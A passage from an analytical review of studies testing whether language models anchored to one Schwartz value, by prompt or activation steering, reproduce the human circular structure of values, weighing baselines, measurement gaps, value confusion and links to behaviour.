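The correlation rose with size within both families that they examined for this, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. It also differed widely between families at similar sizes:

| Model | Rank correlation with the circle |
|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 |
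| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.46 |

Gemma 4 31B reached 0.38, less than the 0.41 of Qwen3.5 4B, a model about an eighth of its size. This agrees with the questionnaire results, where size helped within a family but mattered less than the choice of family.

These figures describe models before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Both anchoring papers used instruction-tuned models. In Qwen3.5 9B, instruction tuning lowered the correlation from 0.46 to 0.24, so a size trend in the untuned models may not hold in the tuned versions that answer questionnaires.

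### Why the two sets of scores don't combine

Llama 3.1 70B's lower disparity (0.10, compared with 0.16 for Llama 3 70B) doesn't show that the newer version fits better, because the two scores come from papers with different methods. Rozen and colleagues measured nineteen values with the PVQ-RR and used short descriptions as anchors, while Yehudai and colleagues measured ten values with the PVQ-40 and used longer anchors. No model appears in both papers, so we can't measure how much these choices affect the score.

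The human maps may differ too. The earlier experiment used Schwartz and Cieciuch's data. Yehudai and colleagues list the sources of their human data on behaviour, but not the source of the correlations between values.

It's also unclear what the 2026 scores measure. The text defines them as 1 minus the disparity, but the caption of the results table calls them correlations. If they are correlations between two maps, the average of 79.4 would correspond to a disparity of 0.37 instead of 0.21. An appendix describes a third measure, the correlation between the two tables of value correlations. The models rank in the same order under the first two readings, but the comparison with the earlier paper is very different.

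### How much the differences mean

Neither paper gives margins of error for these scores. Yehudai and colleagues describe drawing 100 random samples of 500 runs each, which could be used to estimate them, but they don't report how much the scores varied between samples. Even that variation wouldn't include the effect of wording an anchor differently. Such gaps are common. *GYROval* reviews fourteen tests of values or culture in language models and finds reliability statistics for only three.

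Changing the format gives a rough idea of what counts as a small difference. Asking the items in sequence changed the disparity for Llama 3.1 70B by 0.04, twice the gap between the two GPT-OSS models. Changing the mix of runs moved GPT-OSS 120B between 72.4 and 80.3. The GPT-OSS pair is therefore very weak evidence for an effect of size. The gaps for Llama and Gemma 2 are somewhat larger, at 0.05 to 0.08, but confirming them would take repeated experiments with new anchors.

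The papers also lack a chance baseline. Two maps of ten randomly scattered points would have an average similarity of about 16 per cent, and maps of nineteen points even less. All the anchored models score far above this, so chance can't explain the overall match.

A more demanding baseline is a map with only four points, one for each higher-order value, and no order within the groups. If hedonism is placed in openness to change, this map would score 82 per cent against an ideal circle of ten evenly spaced values. With equal weights, only Mixtral and Llama 3 70B exceed that. If the published scores are correlations, the equivalent baseline is 90 per cent, and no model reaches it in any mix.

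With nineteen values, the four-point map has a disparity of 0.20, and five of the six models Rozen and colleagues tested do better. Human maps aren't perfectly even circles, so these baselines are approximate. Still, a similarity of about 80 per cent on the ten values is no evidence that a model orders the values correctly within each group.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) shows how a study can report such a comparison. It measures how well directions in the models' activations fit Schwartz's circle, and reports each fit with a 95 per cent confidence interval, alongside the fit after shuffling the value labels. For the four higher-order values, the fit was about 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is less impressive given that two random sets of four points would average 0.44, although the models' fit was better than the fit with shuffled labels.

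Results for individual values could show where the families differ. Yehudai and colleagues must have calculated a score for each anchor to weight the anchors by fit, but they don't publish these scores. They show maps for four of the models under four mixes, without numbers for individual values. One or two misplaced values could explain the low GPT-OSS scores, or the whole map could be slightly distorted.

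### Frontier models from 2026

No published study seems to have anchored a frontier model released in 2026 on one value and reported its scores on all the others. The newest models in the two anchoring papers, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-235B, date from mid-2025.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest study, *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They gave ten models dilemmas between two opposing values and had GPT-4o rate how strongly each answer expressed a value. In a dilemma about surveillance, for example, a model might have to argue as a security official or as a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the rating was highest when the model argued for the value, lowest when it argued for the opposing one, and in between when it was assigned no side.

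Three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, showed this order for all ten values. Older models from the same families, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, showed it for nine, nine and eight. In ByteDance's Doubao family, the older model showed it for all ten and the newer "Lite" version for seven. But each dilemma sets a value against its opposite, so arguing for one side almost guarantees a lower rating for the other. The dilemmas never pair neighbouring values, so they can't show whether neighbours rise together.

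Zhang and colleagues also ran a test much closer to value anchoring on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. They told each model to act as a person governed by "a single supreme principle", followed by the name and definition of a value. The chosen value rose to first place in all twenty cases, including those for power and hedonism, which had been in the last two places for both models. But the published table gives only the rank of the chosen value, so it doesn't show what happened to the other nine.

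Studies of default values do include newer models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured ten Schwartz values in 106 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It found that the models' default profiles cluster much more tightly than people's, which leaves open how far an anchor could move them apart.

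## Why the pattern appears: shared wording, instruction following or learned value structure

Language models link neighbouring values even when no prompt tells them to value anything, so obedience to the anchor can't explain the whole circle. It is much harder to tell whether a model has learned how people's values go together, or only that the descriptions of neighbouring values mean similar things. The three explanations predict different results:

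| Explanation | What the model does | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | Rates each item by how closely its meaning matches the anchor | The questionnaire's text contains the circle even without a respondent |
| Instruction following | Raises the anchored value because the prompt asks for it | The other values show no circular order |
| Learned value structure | Applies what it has learned about how people who prize one value treat the others | The same order appears without a value in the prompt and extends to behaviour |

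All three explanations can be partly true. A prompt might raise the anchored value because the model follows the instruction, while neighbouring values rise because their meanings are similar. Shared wording and learned value structure also overlap, because a model learns both from the same texts. These two explanations differ most in how they account for opposite values. To treat two values as conflicting rather than unrelated, a model must have learned something about people as well as which meanings are similar.

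Centring the scores hides the difference between a value that is unrelated to the anchor and one that conflicts with it. Suppose a model rates each value only by how close its meaning is to the anchor's. It gives the anchor a 6, and values one to five steps away on the circle a 5, 4, 3.5, 3 and 3. The average over all ten values is 4, so the centred scores are +2, +1, 0, −0.5, −1 and −1. The opposite value now appears to conflict with the anchor, although the model's rating of 3 means "a little like me".

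### The circle in the text of the questionnaire

The questionnaire's wording seems to contain the circle. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2026) turned each PVQ-RR item into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers processed the embeddings with a method they call SQuID and compared the results with human data on internal consistency, correlations between values and MDS maps. They conclude that the embeddings recover the human value structure. No model answered the questionnaire in this analysis, so a human-like map alone doesn't show that a model has learned more than the meaning of the items.

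Pellert and colleagues developed SQuID partly because embeddings don't easily produce negative correlations. *semanticfa* (2026), which presents software for this kind of analysis, illustrates the problem with fifty personality items and the answers of 874,434 people. Across all 1,225 pairs of items, similarity in meaning correlated at 0.46 with the correlation between people's answers, accounting for about 21 per cent of the variance in those answer correlations. Similarity rose steeply as the answer correlations became more positive, but hardly changed as they became more negative. For example, an item about enjoying parties and one about avoiding them would share a topic, even though people who agree with one tend to reject the other.

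Value questionnaires may have less of this problem because PVQ items describe what matters to a person, and opposing values usually concern different topics, such as excitement and safety. The personality result is a reason to look closely at opposing values, but it doesn't show that matching items by meaning would fail on them.

Rozen and colleagues took their anchors from a different questionnaire, which mostly rules out repeated phrases. A model could still match meanings, because both questionnaires express the same definitions and embeddings capture paraphrases well. Yehudai and colleagues used longer anchors, and some of these share words with the anchors for neighbouring values. The anchors for benevolence and universalism both mention "welfare", and those for power and achievement both contain "social".

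Yehudai and colleagues compared full anchors with bare value names, which leave out the shared descriptions. They asked models whether they agreed with statements about personality, politics and ethics. With full anchors, opposing higher-order values produced negatively correlated patterns of agreement. With names alone, the four models whose results they show had only part of the expected pattern. The descriptions therefore contribute to the pattern, but this could be because they share wording or because they clarify what a word like "universalism" means.

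A more direct test would measure how similar each anchor's text is to each questionnaire item, subtract the scores that this similarity predicts, and check whether the remainder still follows the circle. The anchoring studies don't report this test.

### Which values models mistake for each other

If models can't always tell neighbouring values apart, some of the rise in an anchor's neighbours may be confusion. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 models, using 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each basic value. Two other language models had agreed on the main value in each text. Each tested model saw the names of the ten values, without definitions, and chose the three that fitted best. The first choice was correct 68.3 per cent of the time, and the correct value was among the three choices 89.2 per cent of the time.

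The errors cluster around the correct value. Adjacent values made up 50.9 per cent of the wrong first choices, compared with 24.4 per cent if each model had made its usual wrong choices at random. Opposite values made up 6.4 per cent, compared with an expected 10.8 per cent. When a model chose an adjacent value first, it ranked the correct one second or third 87.5 per cent of the time.

People also find these boundaries difficult. Two annotators independently chose the same value for only 62.4 per cent of the texts, so many of the models' errors may be reasonable alternative readings. A model that has learned the human structure perfectly should also confuse neighbouring values more often than opposing ones. The clustering is therefore consistent with both shared wording and learned value structure.

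Models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts, but mistook benevolence for universalism in only 2.9 per cent of the benevolence texts. Distance on the circle is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this imbalance.

If a model misread questionnaire items in the same way, it would often mistake universalism items for benevolence items. A benevolence anchor would then raise universalism more than a universalism anchor raises benevolence. The earlier table of GPT-4o's hundred changes allows a rough check of this. The last two columns below show the changes after subtracting each value's average change across all ten anchors.

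| A and B | A read as B | B read as A | Change in A, anchored on B | Change in B, anchored on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism and benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | +0.43 | +0.35 |
| Conformity and security | 16.5% | 1.9% | +0.38 | +0.04 |
| Tradition and conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | −0.02 | +0.59 |

If misreading explained the effect of anchoring, each pair of values would have a larger number in the fourth column than in the fifth. The pair conformity and security clearly fits this, universalism and benevolence barely does, and tradition and conformity shows the reverse. The comparison is weak evidence because it combines different models, languages and texts, but it gives no sign that confusion between neighbours consistently drives the effect.

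### Prompted and unprompted values inside the model

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* provides the best evidence against instruction following as the source of the circle. The researchers collected 26,334 value-related questions that people had asked chatbots. Models answered each question once without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and once with one that told them to value something, such as stimulation. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value.

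As Abootorabi and colleagues did, the researchers took the average difference in activations between the two groups of answers as the value's direction. This gives one direction for unprompted expression, *u*, and one for prompted expression, *p*. They then split each pair of directions into a shared axis and a difference axis. If *u* and *p* have the same length and point in broadly similar directions, the two axes are simply

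shared = *u* + *p*

difference = *u* − *p*

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, the ten shared axes form a pattern much like Schwartz's circle. Two dimensions capture 72.5 per cent of the variation among these axes, compared with 22 per cent for ten unrelated directions of equal length and 100 per cent for a perfect circle. The difference axes, which capture what the value prompt adds, don't recover the circle, though one would expect them to if the circular order came from obeying the prompt.

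Four tight clusters could produce high agreement in two dimensions even if the ten values were not in the right order. The fit for the four higher-order groups was not far above what random points would give, but the researchers report that the fit for the ten separate values was better than chance.

Much of what the prompt adds is the same for every value. Subtracting *u* from *p* gives ten shifts, one per value, and the average cosine similarity between them is 0.476. If the shifts have equal length, the share that lies along their common direction is

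(1 + 9 × 0.476) / 10 = 0.53

This agrees with the 48 to 68 per cent the researchers report. Pushing a model along the common direction also made it better at following an unrelated instruction about which gender to use in a translation, but barely helped it follow strict formatting rules. The common shift therefore looks like a general tendency to comply. A shift that moves every anchored profile in the same way can't create differences between profiles, so it wouldn't produce a circular map.

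Compliance still matters for the anchored value itself. The researchers added the two directions to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while it answered the PVQ. They also tested each direction after removing its overlap with the other. The table gives the average rise in the targeted value across five languages.

| Direction added | Six-point ratings | Free text, scored out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
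| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the rating scale, the part specific to prompting keeps 73 per cent of the prompted direction's effect, while the part specific to unprompted expression keeps only 27 per cent. In free text, each keeps about half. A questionnaire score for the anchored value may therefore depend heavily on instruction following, while the order of the other values may come from the shared part. These figures cover only the targeted value, so they don't show whether the other nine would lose their order without the shared part.

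The experiment also can't show whether the pattern comes from learned value structure or from values having similar meanings. An answer about helping a neighbour and supporting refugees might express both benevolence and universalism. GPT-4o-mini would then count it for both values, making their directions more alike.

Results are less consistent when models are compared without an anchor. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rank 140 moral statements and compared the structure of these rankings with that of rankings by 35 people. The fit varied with the model family and the wording of the prompt. But the models' maps came from differences between repeated runs, so they have the same weakness as Rozen and colleagues' maps for the basic prompt.

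### Steering one value and testing the others

Abootorabi and colleagues raised each value by changing the activations of two models, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how the other values changed. Instruction following is unlikely to explain the results, because the models had no instruction tuning and the value being raised was not in the prompt.

They compared seven ways of finding a direction for each value. Four use the model's activations for answers that express the value and for answers that don't. The other three adjust the direction until the model produces the desired answers. The table shows each method's results for Qwen3.5 9B: its rank correlation with the circle, computed as before, and how much more often the model chose the answer expressing the targeted value over a neutral answer.

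| Method | Based on | Match with the circle | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activations | 0.51 | 10.0 |
| CAA | Activations | 0.46 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 0.40 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 0.27 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | Desired answers | 0.12 | 8.9 |
| OPT | Desired answers | 0.11 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | Desired answers | 0.03 | 5.5 |

OPT raised the targeted value about as well as SAS did, although its directions hardly follow Schwartz's circle. A model can therefore express one value more strongly without showing the relations to other values that the circle predicts, so successfully anchoring it to one value is no evidence that the rest of its profile will follow.

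To examine the other values, Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model towards each of the twenty values in turn and measured the change in accuracy on all twenty. In the resulting 20 × 20 table, some rows are high because steering towards that value helps almost everywhere. Some columns are high because that value is easy to improve. The researchers correct for both by subtracting the row and column averages. In the usual form of this correction, the corrected effect of steering value *a* on value *b* is

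corrected effect = change − average for *a* − average for *b* + overall average

Suppose that steering towards power raises accuracy by 10 points on average, that hedonism gains 8 points on average across sources, and that the overall average gain is 5 points. The expected gain for hedonism under power steering is then 10 + 8 − 5 = 13 points. If hedonism actually gains 12 points, the corrected effect is 12 − 13 = −1 point.

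This correction improves on the rotated averages in the questionnaire experiment because it adjusts for strong anchors and popular values in each pair, not only in the average. But a value can now score negative even if it rose, as Hedonism did in the example after gaining 12 points. The paper's claim that steering "suppresses" opposing values is therefore stronger than the corrected table can support, since those values may only have gained less than expected.

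The corrected effects tend to fall with distance around the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues averaged them at each of the ten possible distances and computed the rank correlation with closeness, where 1 means that the effect falls at every step. The methods based on activations scored between 0.33 and 0.83 on Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 on Llama. The methods based on desired answers scored between 0.08 and 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama. With only ten distances, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance, so the highest scores among the activation methods are convincing but the lowest aren't. Even when the correlation is high, the averages can hide exceptions.

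Literal wording explains little of the match with the circle. When another model paraphrased every question and answer, CAA's match on Qwen stayed at 0.46 and SAS's fell from 0.51 to 0.44. But paraphrases keep the original meaning, so similarities between the descriptions of neighbouring values could still explain the pattern.

Shared examples explain more of the pattern. Most of the answers came from arguments that annotators could label with several values, so neighbouring values may have drawn on the same texts. When the researchers favoured arguments with only one label, CAA's match fell to 0.32 and SAS's to 0.31, though only about half the examples had a single label even then. The match of the models' unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so part of the drop may come from the different sample of texts.

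Abootorabi and colleagues don't compare steering with prompting. A follow-up study could anchor the same models through the prompt and repeat the 20 × 20 test. If both tables had the same exceptions, prompting and steering would probably be acting on the same structure. The comparison would need instruction-tuned models, in which, as noted earlier, the match is weaker.

### From questionnaires to behaviour

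Learned structure should also help a model predict how a person with a certain value behaves. Yehudai and colleagues gave their anchored models five questionnaires about behaviour and personality. For each questionnaire, they calculated how the models' ten value scores correlated with the behaviours, then compared these correlations with published human ones. A score of 100 means the two sets of correlations have the same pattern.

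| Questionnaire | What it covers | Average of seven models | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity game | Keeping or giving away 15 shekels | 77.7 | 59.4 |
| Everyday behaviour | How often someone does 85 things | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| Big Five | Personality traits | 64.4 | 54.9 |
| Donations | Support for nine kinds of causes | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Prosocialness | Helping, sharing and empathy | 39.1 | −4.1 |

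The scores use the mix of anchored and unanchored runs that gave the best maps. With equal weights for the ten anchors and no unanchored runs, the score for the charity game rises to 81.8 and for prosocialness to 42.2, while Llama 3 8B gets 1.0 on prosocialness. The models completed the value and behaviour questionnaires independently, with only the anchor linking the two, so they couldn't make their behaviour fit value ratings they had just given.

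These results are good evidence that anchoring affects more than answers to the value questionnaire, but some of the scores are based on very few numbers. Prosocialness gives one score per person, so its similarity score is based on only ten correlations, one for each value. With so few, a similarity below about 63 could easily be chance, and even the best model, Qwen3-235B, reached only 60.4. Yehudai and colleagues mark nearly all the scores as significant, but they tested whether the average of 100 resamples differed from zero. Because the resamples come from the same runs, this test mostly shows that the model's answers are stable.

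The charity game is similarly limited because it involves one decision, which participants reported in two ways, and the human data come from 46 students. With so few people, a true correlation of zero can easily appear as anything from −0.29 to 0.29. Everyday behaviour is a much firmer comparison, with 19 groups of behaviours and therefore 190 correlations. But psychologists chose those behaviours to express the nineteen values, so a model could do well by matching descriptions.

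The scores also ignore how strong the correlations are. If the correlations between values and giving ran from −0.3 to 0.3 in people and from −0.9 to 0.9 in a model, in the same pattern, the similarity score would be 100. The simulated people would still be caricatures, because a single value would almost fully determine whether someone gives.

One variation separates instruction following from inference better than the main experiment. Instead of stating the value, Yehudai and colleagues showed the models a PVQ that an anchored model had already filled out. The average similarity to human behaviour fell from 59.0 to 41.5, but the models differed widely:

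| Model | Stated value | Filled-out PVQ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65.6 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.5 | 60.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.1 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.9 | 18.4 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 61.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.4 | 16.8 |

The first four models could predict from forty ratings how a person would behave, without being told to prioritise any value. That fits learned value structure, although the models might only have matched the highly rated items with similar behaviours. The last three models apparently needed someone to state the value. They include Qwen3-235B, the largest of the seven, so size alone doesn't provide this ability.

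Evidence from models without an anchor seems less encouraging. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions, each offering four actions that expressed different values. The correlation between PVQ-40 scores and the values behind the chosen actions averaged 0.32 for ten models and was 0.41 for 47 people. The researchers conclude that neither models nor people act much on the values they report.

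This doesn't contradict the results for anchored models, because the two studies measure different things. Huang and colleagues test whether the values that score highest on a questionnaire are also favoured most often in practical choices. Those choices depend partly on the situations, since few requests for advice may call for pleasure or tradition. Yehudai and colleagues test whether behaviour changes when the value changes. A power persona could give away less money than a benevolence persona even if both usually chose to give. With ten values, correlations of 0.32 and 0.41 are also too uncertain to show that people are more consistent than models.

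A second experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to anchoring. Four models either chose the action that best reflected a stated value or answered as a person who strongly endorsed it. In the first task, they were right 88.7 per cent of the time on average. The persona instruction lowered accuracy, most of all for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost 3.9 per cent on average and 6.6 per cent for achievement. Models therefore follow an anchor in these choices nearly as well as they recognise the value.

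Huang and colleagues call the drop "role-play resistance" and report that it reaches 10 per cent on questions where the model had first recognised the right action. But that selection leaves out every question on which the persona could have improved the answer, so it exaggerates the loss. Some of the drop may be realistic, because a person who strongly values achievement also cares about other things and won't always choose the most ambitious option.
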